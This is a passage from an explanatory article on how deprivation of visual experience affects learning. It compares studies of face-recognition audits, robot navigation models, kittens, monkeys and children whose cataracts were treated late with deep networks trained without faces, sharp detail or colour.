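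All three vendors then updated their programs. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women.

The improvement shows that the errors were avoidable, but it does not show that they were caused by photographs missing from the training data. Microsoft, for example, said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so the vendors may have improved more on this test than in general.

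### Robots in corridors and snow

A robot's training data can leave out events as well as places. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five navigation models on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. Each model compares recent camera images with a picture of the goal to predict where the robot should move next. The models learned by imitating recordings of robots that people had steered, about 70 hours for GNM and 80 for ViNT.

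The table shows three of the tests: a straight corridor less than 4 metres long, a 28-metre loop through an office, and a 19-metre route across a snowy car park. Any collision ended the run.

| Model | Corridor runs with a collision | Office runs with a collision | Average distance from the goal at the end, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 1.1 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 m |
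| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Guerrier and colleagues think the models collide because their training recordings contain too few obstacles and recoveries from mistakes, and because the models have no explicit way to reason about the shape of their surroundings. The first explanation is plausible, since a person steering a robot rarely drives it into a desk, but the researchers inferred it from the collisions, and nobody retrained a model on such examples to check it. Collision rates in the office ranged from 10% to 90%, and the researchers say the later models had only slightly more training data than GNM and ViNT. If so, a shortage of recordings can't be the only reason for the worst results.

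Unfamiliar surroundings weren't always the hardest. GNM came much closer to its goal in the snow than in the office, where it stopped 9.5 metres short on average, partly because of collisions. In another indoor test, the four-legged robot had to choose the right doorway from several similar ones. NoMaD signalled that it had reached the goal in all five runs, but it was 8 metres away on average.

The researchers also added blur or glare to the stored pictures of the corridor route and tested GNM and ViNT again. Both models still ended within about 0.6 metres of the goal on average. But with blur, GNM recognised that it had arrived in only one of three runs, and ViNT in two.

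## Visual deprivation in animals and people

The robots had trouble in places that differed from their recordings in many ways at once. With animals, researchers can withhold one kind of visual experience from birth, such as seeing faces, and keep the rest of the animal's life as normal as possible. Researchers can't do this to children, but some children are born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens so that light gets through but no clear image does. If surgeons remove the cataracts years later, tests can show which abilities developed without clear images and which the child can still learn.

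### Closing one eye

In *Single-Cell Responses in Striate Cortex of Kittens Deprived of Vision in One Eye* (1963), Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one eye shut in young kittens and later reopened it. They then recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, most of these cells respond to both eyes. In the deprived cats, hardly any responded to the eye that had been shut, and the cats behaved as if that eye were blind.

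Hubel and Wiesel also found that many cells in kittens with little or no visual experience already responded to both eyes, so closing one eye must have undone existing connections. Closing both eyes left more cells responsive than the results for one eye would suggest, though many responded abnormally and fewer than usual responded to both eyes. Wiesel and Hubel concluded that the eyes compete for cells, so the damage to a closed eye's connections depends partly on what the other eye receives.

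The same closure had no such effect in adult cats. Hubel and Wiesel found in 1970 that kittens' susceptibility begins around the fourth week of life, declines after the sixth to eighth week and disappears at about three months. This is the classic example of a critical period. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* (Czarnek-Chudzik, Toro and colleagues, 2024) describes such periods as genetically programmed stages when the brain is most open to change. It also uses the term "sensitive period", which many researchers prefer if later learning is harder but still possible.

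Different abilities can have different critical periods. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the critical period in humans ends at age four or five for seeing depth with two eyes, and at six to eight for using both eyes together.

A lasting deficit can arise because an ability never developed, because it developed and then disappeared through disuse, or because it developed late and remained below normal. Researchers need tests from several stages of life to tell these outcomes apart.

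| Outcome | At the start of deprivation | Just after it ends | After years of normal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Built but lost through disuse | Present | Absent or weak | Absent or weak |
| Built late and incompletely | Absent | Absent | Present but below normal |

Wiesel and Hubel could identify a loss because they had evidence from the start of life. Studies of human patients, however, usually begin after surgery, when an ability that never developed looks the same as one the patient has lost.

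### Kittens among stripes

Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, let kittens use both eyes but restricted the patterns they saw. They kept the kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes on its wall. A wide collar hid the kitten's own body from view. Afterwards, the kittens seemed blind to lines of the orientation they had not seen. In recordings from one cat from each group, most cells responded most strongly to lines close to the familiar orientation, and none responded most strongly to lines close to the missing one.

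Stryker and Sherk (1975) repeated the experiment and failed to reproduce the bias. As safeguards, they sampled cells at regular intervals and recorded from each cat without knowing which stripes it had seen. The deprivation may have been incomplete, because a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which changes the orientation of the stripes on its retina. Stryker and colleagues (1978) used goggles that kept the stripes fixed relative to the head, and did find a bias towards the familiar orientation.

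In *Influence of experience on orientation maps in cat visual cortex*, Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999) avoided the problem of choosing cells by imaging whole patches of cortex. The orientation the cats had seen took up as much as twice the area of the one they had not. Cells for every orientation were still present, so the cats did not need to see an orientation for their cortex to represent it.

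### Monkeys that had not seen faces

Adult macaque monkeys have face patches, small regions of the cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these regions depend on seeing faces. The researchers raised three rhesus macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Four other monkeys grew up normally, with company.

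The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains repeatedly while showing them pictures. By about 200 days of age, the control monkeys had face patches in the usual places, and these stayed in place across sessions. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face patches. Excluding the parts of the region that preferred objects, the pattern of face responses correlated between sessions at 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys.

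The deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places, and their hand patches were larger than the controls' (311 cubic millimetres on average, compared with 202). The map of the visual field across their cortex was also normal. These results make a general failure of development very unlikely. The cortex where face patches normally form still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

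An earlier study, Sugita's *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), seems to point the other way. Sugita raised Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any human or monkey faces, then tested them with photographs. According to the abstract, the macaques preferred faces to other objects and could tell individual human faces apart, as well as individual monkey faces.

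The two findings can both be true, because Sugita tested behaviour and Arcaro and colleagues looked for specialised regions. A monkey with no region devoted to faces might still tell two faces apart by the spacing of dark spots, for example, as it would tell apart two unfamiliar toys. But Arcaro and colleagues also dispute the behavioural result, pointing out that in Sugita's statistics neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects nor their ability to tell faces apart was significant, while both were significant in his controls. With so few monkeys, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the ability was absent, but it doesn't establish that it was present.

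Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys behaved differently from Sugita's. The researchers tracked their gaze over 19 pictures containing both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In the controls, the preference for faces appeared before the face patches did. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that young monkeys learn to look at whatever matters in their surroundings, and that repeatedly looking straight at faces makes the part of the cortex that handles the centre of the visual field specialise in them.

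But they did not show the deprived monkeys any faces before the age of 90 days, so an early preference could have faded by then. The review *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites tests of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces as support for a coarse representation of faces that doesn't depend on experience. Arcaro and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that a preference is hard to distinguish from a learned one if it needs experience to survive. The distinction still matters for classifying the outcome, because a preference that exists at three weeks and is gone at three months has been lost rather than never acquired.

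There is better evidence that the face patches themselves never formed. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned normally raised macaques from the age of one month to two years. The cortex had some organisation at one month, but the face patches emerged only over the first year. A few face cells may exist at birth but be too sparse for a scanner to detect.

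It is also unclear whether late experience can make up for the loss. After their deprivation, Sugita's monkeys spent a month seeing either human or monkey faces. They soon became good at telling apart faces of that species but had marked difficulty with the other. They still preferred the first species up to a year later, though by then they lived with other monkeys. This suggests that a sensitive period for faces can stay open until an animal first sees them, even after two years. But *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review from the group that raised monkeys behind masks, reports that those monkeys' face regions stayed weaker than normal even after they had seen faces. This could be because a critical period had ended, or because the monkeys kept a habit of looking at hands and so got less experience of faces than their surroundings offered.

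### Cataracts treated in infancy

Babies with dense cataracts in both eyes cannot see faces or any other detailed pattern. In Canada, surgeons usually operate within months of birth, so these patients have had many years of vision by the time researchers test them as adults. Gao, Maurer and Nishimura (2013), in *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation*, summarise earlier studies which found that these adults have trouble recognising a face from a new angle, telling apart two faces that differ only in the position of the features, and recognising famous people.

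Babies can't do most of these things either, so the missing months seem to have harmed abilities that normally develop years later. Researchers call this a sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that early input prepares brain circuits that the child needs only later. A test soon after surgery can therefore miss a deficit that appears only as other children improve.

Gao and colleagues looked for the same effect in the perception of emotions. Ten adults who had missed patterned vision for roughly the first two to ten months of life, and ten adults with normal sight, rated how similar the emotions were in 171 pairs of photographs of one woman's face. The controls' ratings fitted four scales: pleasantness, arousal, power and intensity. The patients' ratings showed no clear scale for arousal, and the way they grouped the emotions resembled that of typical seven-year-olds.

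The difference between patients and controls is modest. Average ratings correlated at 0.90 between two random halves of the control group, and at 0.77 between half the controls and half the patients. But the correlation between two halves of the patient group was also only 0.80, so the patients differed from one another almost as much as from the controls. In an earlier study, patients matched strong expressions across different people's faces as accurately as controls did. The patients in Gao and colleagues' study may therefore have differed from controls more in fine judgements about emotions than in the ability to recognise them.

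### First sight after years of blindness

Where eye surgeons are scarce, children can wait far longer. In *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, May, Arach and colleagues (2022) reviewed 42 studies of people who became blind in both eyes in their first year, usually from cataracts, and stayed blind for at least two years. To find lasting effects, they focused on abilities that researchers had compared with a control group's at least six months after treatment.

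The patients usually performed within the normal range when judging colours, recognising simple flat shapes and telling faces from non-faces. They also perceived biological motion, which researchers test by showing only a few moving dots attached to a person's joints.

The patients did worse at detecting faint patterns (contrast sensitivity) and at recognising solid or partly hidden shapes. They also did poorly at using vision to guide movement and on motion coherence, which is the ability to see which way a cloud of dots is drifting when only some move together. May and colleagues suspect a lasting problem with identifying faces too, but few of the studies on this had a control group. Some patients improved at faces and complex shapes after years or decades of sight, and one person's motion coherence was in the normal range 20 years after treatment.

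An ability that survives blindness may still have been learned. Dense cataracts let some light through, which may be enough to learn about colour and rough size, and patients may have learned about biological motion from moving their own bodies. In recordings of brain activity, the patients' responses to biological motion looked like those of sighted people, but their responses to faces and motion coherence did not, even in some tasks that they performed well. They may have learned to do those tasks in a different way.

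These conclusions rest on few people. The median study had four participants and the largest had 58, and May and colleagues suspect that some individuals took part in several studies. The tests also varied. One early study tested colour vision by having a patient name the colours of dyed silk, while later ones used standard or computerised tests.

Surgery doesn't give these patients normal eyes, either. Among 149 patients with usable records, average acuity after treatment was 1.06 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is normal, so letters had to be about 11 times as large for them to read as for a person with normal sight. Patients who had been blind for longer tended to see less sharply, but the correlation was only 0.34, so duration accounts for about 12% of the variation. Many patients also have nystagmus (involuntary eye movement) or eyes that point in different directions. A patient may therefore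 fail to recognise a complex shape because the image is blurred or moving, rather than because the brain can't interpret it.

### Matching touch to sight

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight if they gained vision. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held and colleagues (2011) tested a version of this question with five children in India within about two days of eye surgery. Each child felt a block-like shape, then tried to pick it out by sight from two shapes. They were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

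The same children matched one felt shape to another 98% of the time and one seen shape to another 92% of the time. They could evidently see the shapes well enough to tell them apart, so poor acuity can't explain their initial failure to match touch to sight. They gained that ability within days, which is hard to reconcile with a critical period that had ended years before.

Maimon and colleagues gave a similar test to two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, four or five days after surgery for cataracts in both eyes. Each got nine out of ten right. Someone guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, so the boys could almost certainly match the shapes. A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, scored six out of ten. He had normal acuity in his other eye and should have found the task easy, so a score on ten trials may be a poor measure of a child's ability.

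It is also uncertain when the two boys lost their sight. Records of a child's first months are often missing in poorer countries, and doctors may have to rely on what the parents remember. Within five days of surgery, the younger boy had normal acuity in one eye, which is better than any patient's acuity reported in May and colleagues' review. His cataracts may therefore have become dense only after he had learned to see. Maimon and colleagues, who classified both boys as blind from birth, propose using tests of depth perception to establish when a child lost their sight. Neither boy could combine the images from his two eyes, whereas four of five children who had recently lost the sight of one eye through injury could. Five children are too few to show how often such a test would be wrong.

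### Years to recalibrate

Learning to guide the hand by sight takes longer than learning to match shapes. In *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* (2022), Senna, Piller and colleagues tested 20 Ethiopian children and young people between one day and ten years after surgery to remove cataracts from both eyes. The patients were between 5 and 19 years old when they had the surgery. There were no complete records of when the cataracts began, but all the patients had nystagmus, a sign of early blindness, and their families said their eyes had been white since birth.

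The participants pointed at a target while wearing goggles with a prism that shifted everything about 11 degrees to the right. They could see where their fingertip ended up, but not their arm moving. Sighted people miss to the right at first and correct themselves within a few attempts. When the prism comes off, they miss to the left for a while, which shows that they have changed the mapping between what they see and where they reach. Senna and colleagues combined the correction and the later leftward error into an index from 0 (no recalibration) to 1 (complete recalibration).

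There were two control groups of 20 German participants, one matched to the patients by age and the other by both age and acuity. Members of the second group looked through a filter that blurred their vision to a particular patient's level.

| Group | Recalibration index |
|---|---|
| Patients | 0.30 |
| Controls with matching blur | 0.57 |
| Controls with normal vision | 0.69 |

Blur accounts for some of the patients' difficulty but not most of it. Immaturity doesn't explain it, since sighted children aged six and seven scored 0.62. Four patients could see well enough to take the test before surgery as well as after. A few days after the operation, they could see stripes about twice as fine as before, but their average index had not improved.

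Recalibration improved with time. Thirteen patients retook the test 4 to 16 months after their first test following surgery, and their average index rose from 0.24 to 0.41, although their acuity did not change significantly. Their pointing was as variable as before, so steadier movements can't explain the gain. Among 14 patients who had also been in a study of how people combine sight with touch, those who did well on one task tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.58). Senna and colleagues suggest that the patients were gradually learning how the positions they saw corresponded to positions felt by the body.

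This is the clearest case of an ability that develops late, but the study can't establish whether it ever develops fully. Senna and colleagues estimate that patients reach the level of the blurred controls about two years after surgery. However, they set their fitted curve in advance to level off at the controls' average, so it couldn't have shown that patients stop short of it. The timing is also very uncertain. Two years is when the curve has covered 95% of the distance to the controls' average, but the ends of the confidence interval would put that point anywhere from about one to six years after surgery.

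A filter can imitate a patient's blur but not nystagmus. Before anyone wore the prism, the variance of the patients' pointing errors was 45 times that of the blurred controls. The groups also came from different countries, and Senna and colleagues did some of the testing at schools for the blind in Ethiopia, so schooling and medical care may have contributed to the difference. A closer comparison group would be Ethiopian children who had learned to see normally, developed cataracts later in childhood and then had the same operation.

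## Neural networks deprived of faces, sharpness or colour

The children who gained sight late differed from their comparison groups in more than what they had seen. With a neural network, researchers can in principle change only the training images. They can also record from every unit and repeat the training from new random weights. These experiments resemble the one that withheld drawings from CLIP, but researchers removed faces, sharp detail or colour, following studies of animals and patients.

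### AlexNet without faces

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlexNet could learn to process faces from pictures of other things. ImageNet has no category for faces, but people appear in many of its pictures. A face-detection program screened the 1.28 million training images, and two people then checked what was left. The researchers deleted an image if either person found a human or monkey face in it, even a partial or cartoon one. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 remaining images, about half the usual number. This left 662,619 images in 736 of the 1,000 categories.

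After training AlexNet on these images, the researchers kept its convolutional layers and trained two new readouts. One sorted pictures into 204 kinds of object plus faces, with 70 training pictures of each. The other identified 133 people, with 250 photographs of each. For comparison, they did the same with an AlexNet already trained on all of ImageNet.

| Test | Chance | AlexNet without faces | Standard AlexNet |
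|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures into all 205 categories | 0.5% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Recognising a face as a face | 0.5% | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Identifying one of 133 people | 0.75% | 69.3% | 65.9% |

The deprived network was worse at recognising that a face was a face, but slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest one explanation for both results. In the standard network, the features of different faces were similar to one another and different from those of objects. In the deprived network, the features of faces were more spread out and closer to those of objects, so faces were harder to separate from objects but easier to separate from one another. ResNet-18, a deeper network, showed the same pattern. When trained without faces, it scored 92.9% at recognising faces and 65.3% at identifying people, compared with 96.0% and 59.8% when trained with them.

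However, only the convolutional layers were trained without faces. The readout for identifying people learned from 33,250 labelled photographs of faces, and its first layer had about 177 million weights (43,264 inputs times 4,096 outputs). The experiment therefore shows that features learned from objects contain enough information to tell people apart, but not that a network can do so without any experience of faces.

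The standard network had also trained on almost twice as many images as the face-deprived one, in more categories. This could explain some of its advantage in recognising faces, but it doesn't easily explain why that network was worse at identifying people. A better control would be a network trained on 662,619 images from the same 736 categories, with faces left in.

Xu and colleagues then looked for channels that preferred faces. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each of which detects one pattern. Two channels in the deprived network responded significantly more to faces than to any object category, compared with four in the standard network. The networks differed more in how strongly these channels preferred faces. Their average response to faces was 3.63 times the response to the next-best category in the standard network, but only 1.29 times in the deprived one. Five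 more deprived copies each had one or two such channels, so the channels were not a chance result of one set of starting weights. But the researchers examined only one standard AlexNet, whose four channels had ratios from 1.43 to 6.66, and other copies might have given a different average.

People recognise upright faces much better than upside-down ones, and the difference is larger for faces than for most objects. Psychologists take this inversion effect as a sign that people process a face as a whole instead of feature by feature. In the standard AlexNet, the two most selective face channels responded more strongly to 20 upright faces than to the same faces upside down. In the deprived network, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The test measured only how strongly channels respond, so it doesn't show whether either network recognises upside-down faces less accurately.

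### Face units before any training

Even an untrained network can have units that respond more to faces than to other pictures. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted each channel at each image position as a separate unit, giving 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. Chance alone would produce about 43 at most at the threshold they used. These units also responded more to new sets of faces, which they would not do if the first result were due to chance.

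Like faces, 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had units that preferred them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Baek and colleagues found more such units for categories whose pictures produced similar responses in the untrained network (correlation 0.59). They suggest that objects with a simple, distinctive layout, such as a face or a round flower, are most likely to match some random combination of filters.

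A simple classifier trained on the responses of the face units could tell faces from other pictures. This makes the deprived AlexNet harder to interpret, because some of the information its readouts used may have come from the network's design rather than from what it had learned about objects. Training the same readouts on an untrained AlexNet would show how much came from the design.

Baek and colleagues next trained networks on three sets of images: 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, the whole of ImageNet, and ImageNet with extra faces. After training on the set without faces, the face units were less selective than in untrained networks, and face detection was worse. Both improved after training on the set with extra faces. The deprived network had lost some of the selectivity it started with, but a test done only after training might suggest that it had never developed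 much.

But face selectivity also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains plenty of faces, so a lack of faces isn't the only possible cause. Training on ImageNet doesn't reward a network for detecting faces, and may have adapted the units to other tasks. The set without faces also had half as many categories as ordinary ImageNet, so the two differed in more than faces.

The untrained units even showed an inversion effect, responding less to upside-down faces, which suggests that a network can show this effect without any experience of faces. Training on objects may have removed the effect from the deprived AlexNet, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different pictures and defined their face units differently.

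Researchers have also tried the reverse, training a network on nothing but faces. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared four AlexNets that had the same design and training objective but were trained on different images. For each network, they used 50 dimensions to summarise how it grouped 22,248 pictures of objects. Food, for example, scores highly on one such dimension. They then measured how consistently those dimensions recurred in 162 other vision models. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that every dimension recurs in every model.

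| Training images | Average recurrence |
|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet) | 0.106 |

The collection of faces was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so the face network's low score was not due to a shortage of images. The score doesn't measure ability, since a network could be excellent at recognising people and still group teapots and bicycles in an unusual way. Most of the other models had learned from varied pictures, so the comparison favours networks trained on such pictures. Mahner and colleagues say the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety, because the four collections also differ in size and composition.

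### Blur early in training

All of these experiments left images out throughout training. Studies of critical periods test whether it matters when the images are left out. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract by blurring the pictures a network saw early in training and then switching to sharp ones.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. They blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail. Each network trained on blurred pictures for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training images) and then on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs. A longer period of blur therefore increased the total training without reducing the training on sharp pictures.

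If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained on sharp pictures from the start, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the pictures for 40 epochs but varied when the blur began. It did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or none when it began late.

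Not every kind of wrong input did lasting harm:

| Early training | Effect after normal training resumed |
|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Severe and lasting |
| Random noise instead of pictures | Lasting but milder |
| Upside-down pictures | Little or none |
| Category labels swapped around | Little or none |

Surprisingly, noise did less harm than blur, even though a blurred dog still looks something like a dog. Achille and colleagues argue that the network learned something false from blurred pictures, that images have no fine structure, but learned nothing about natural images from noise. They compare this to animals raised in the dark, whose critical period can last longer than that of animals raised in the light. The network still had to memorise a label for each noise pattern. The researchers chose this over blank pictures because a network trained on blanks quickly becomes unable to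 learn anything else.

The network's filters give some support to this account of blur. After normal training, many first-layer filters responded to fine detail, but the filters stayed smooth when the researchers restored sharp pictures too late. Upside-down pictures contain the same kinds of edges and textures as upright ones, and swapped labels mostly require a change to the readout, so neither would force the network to rebuild its early layers.

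To find out when a network stops adapting, Achille and colleagues measured how much its output depends on its weights. For a small change δw in the weights, the change in the network's output probabilities is approximately

change in output ≈ δw · F δw

where F is a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix. If its entries are large, even small changes to the weights alter the answers. The researchers tracked the sum of the entries on its diagonal. It rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy began to level off, and a network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. They suggest that the network forms its important connections during the rise and can no longer reorganise them afterwards. This is a correlation, and they matched the two curves with a formula that had three adjustable constants, which makes a good match easier to obtain.

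The network was learning more slowly by the time the sharp pictures arrived, but this simpler explanation can't account for all of the damage. In the main experiment, the learning rate, which controls how far each error shifts the weights, fell by 3% per epoch, to about 16% of its starting value by epoch 60 and 5% by epoch 100. When Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, the critical period lasted longer but did not disappear. The constant rate was only a fiftieth of the original starting rate, though. Raising the rate again when the sharp pictures return would be a stricter test of whether the damage is permanent.

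The effect also appeared in ResNet-18 and in a non-convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, and was stronger in deeper networks. The networks and the pictures were all small.

### One weak input out of two

Blurring whole images resembles having cataracts in both eyes. The closest experiment to sewing shut one eye of the kittens is in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022). They cut each CIFAR-10 picture in half and fed the halves into separate pathways that joined later in the network. They blurred the right half early in training, then trained the network on two sharp halves for another 180 epochs.

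To measure which half each unit depended on, they held one half fixed, changed the other, and recorded how much the unit's response varied. If V₁ is the variance caused by changing the half that was once blurred, and V₂ the variance caused by changing the other, the score is

(V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

A unit that depends equally on both halves scores 0, and one that depends only on the half that was always sharp scores −1. For example, if the variances were 2 and 6, the score would be (2 − 6)/(2 + 6) = −0.5.

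After normal training, the scores clustered around 0. After a long enough period of blur, they clustered around −1, even after 180 further epochs with both halves sharp. Accuracy fell much less than one would expect from the scores, because half a picture is often enough to recognise a ship or a frog, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

In a second experiment, both halves were sharp but came from different pictures, and the network had to name one or the other at random. This imitates a squint, in which the two eyes point in different directions. When the halves matched again, most units still depended on only one of them. The researchers found the same problem in a transformer that identified actions from two frames of a video. Mismatched frames early in training lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%, presumably because one frame can't show which way something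 is moving.

Kleinman and colleagues think that the inputs compete, and they use a very simple network to show how. In a linear network with one layer and uncorrelated inputs, the training step for each weight depends only on that weight and on how its own input relates to the answer, so removing one input doesn't affect what the network learns from the others. With a second layer, the inputs share weights, and removing one can delay what the network learns from another. The simple two-layer network eventually recovers, but the ordinary deep networks in the experiments did not.

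The critical period also depended on the training task. When the researchers hid parts of both video frames and trained the transformer to fill them in, mismatched frames early on did little harm to its later ability to identify actions. The other frame makes a missing patch easier to fill in, so this task encourages the network to combine the two. The comparison is imperfect, because this network learned the names of the actions only after the mismatch had ended, whereas the other network had been learning from unreliable labels during it. Still, the same kind of network suffered far less from the same temporary fault, so faulty early input does not inevitably cause a critical period.

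### When a blurred start seems to help

Every sighted person starts life with blurred vision, which is odd if early blur harms a network. Newborns would need letters at least 30 times as large as an adult with normal sight does. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) proposed that this blur is useful because it hides details and so makes a baby rely on the layout of a whole face. A child whose cataracts surgeons remove years later skips this stage, and might have trouble with faces for that reason rather than because a critical period has ended. Patients usually still see poorly after late surgery, but their acuity is much higher than a newborn's, which is what "high" means in the title.

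Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise faces, first with 250 epochs of heavily blurred photographs and then with 250 epochs of sharp ones. They compared it with a network trained on sharp photographs for all 500 epochs. The network that started with blurred photographs did better on average across test photographs ranging from sharp to very blurred.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but objected to the conclusion. Starting with blurred photographs had lowered accuracy on sharp ones. It had raised accuracy only on blurred photographs, which the other network had never seen. The advantage might therefore come from training on blurred photographs at any stage, rather than from starting with them.

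The researchers tested this by training a network on a mix of blurred and sharp photographs throughout. It did better on average than the network that started with blurred photographs. They then trained two networks on the mix for 500 epochs, but first trained one on blurred photographs alone for 250 epochs. That network did worse at every level of blur, despite the extra training. Because a distant face looks small, not blurred, the researchers also replaced the blurred test photographs with shrunken ones. Starting with blurred photographs still gave no advantage.

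Vogelsang and colleagues had found that a blurred start produced filters that covered a larger area, which might help with whole faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore trained new readouts on the two networks' features to recognise unfamiliar faces, indoor scenes and flowers. Features from the network without the blurred start worked better for these tasks. Using milder blur narrowed the gap for unfamiliar faces but did not reverse it. Most of these comparisons rest on only three or four runs.

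So the claims that early blur harms networks and that it helps them conflict less than they seem to. Achille and colleagues tested only on sharp pictures, and the face networks also did worse on sharp pictures after a blurred start. The apparent benefit came from training on a wider range of images, which is also what a network gains when engineers add sketches to its training data. The networks are therefore not evidence for the proposal about children, though these results don't refute it, because newborns can't see a mixture of sharp and blurred faces.

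A later study from the same group, *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), applies the idea to colour, which newborns also see poorly. It tested ten children who were born blind and had gained sight through surgery months or years earlier. They recognised noticeably fewer objects in pictures without colour than in colour pictures, while sighted children of the same age did about equally well with both. May and colleagues found that such patients can usually judge colours normally, which is compatible with this result because a child can see colours well and still depend on them too much.

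The study attributes the difference to starting out with a mature sense of colour. It reports a similar effect in neural networks, which are less affected by the loss of colour if their training begins with grey pictures. The objection about blur applies here too. Training on grey pictures should make a network better at recognising them whatever the order, so the relevant comparison is with a network trained on grey and coloured pictures mixed together.

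### Shape and texture

Researchers also hope that a poor start will make networks rely less on texture. The standard measure comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Geirhos and others. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to name the object. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that match either shape or texture:

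shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored about 96%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored about 22%. The researchers also repainted ImageNet in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images scored 81%, so the low score was not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

The shape-bias score excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a network were shown 100 pictures of cats with elephant texture and labelled nine "cat", one "elephant" and ninety something else, its shape bias would be 90% but it would be nearly useless. The score therefore means little without the network's accuracy.

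Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour all improved on a schedule based on measurements of people's vision from infancy to adulthood. They report a very high shape bias. The growth of contrast sensitivity mattered more than the decrease in blur. One possible reason is that the textures of fur and skin consist largely of faint differences in brightness, while an animal's outline against the sky is a strong difference. If so, hiding faint differences removes texture more selectively than blur, which also softens outlines.

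This would also explain how early deprivation can help one ability and harm another. A network that can't use texture has to find another way to tell cats from elephants, as it does when trained on repainted pictures. But if the benefit comes from keeping the network from using a shortcut, engineers may not have to copy the order of human development to get it.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

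Achille and colleagues plotted their networks' results beside those of kittens, and the curves look strikingly similar, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. The networks had all of their input blurred. The researchers compared them with kittens that had one eye closed because there were too few measurements of animals with cataracts to draw a comparable curve. The kittens were tested on how finely they could see, and the networks on naming objects. An epoch has no fixed length in days, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and many processes start fast and then level off. The researchers say they don't mean to present networks as a valid model of the brain.

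Biologists attribute critical periods to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Networks have no such chemistry, yet temporary blur did them lasting harm under the usual training procedure. A learner can therefore have a critical period merely because of how it learns. Only experiments on animals can show whether this contributes to critical periods in kittens.

Closing one of a kitten's eyes is a closer parallel. In both cases the researchers weakened one of two inputs, restored it, and found that individual cells or units responded mainly to the other. Wiesel and Hubel had to infer that the eyes compete, but Kleinman and colleagues could show how two inputs that share weights come to affect each other. However, the two pathways in their networks received different halves of a picture, while a kitten's eyes see mostly the same scene.

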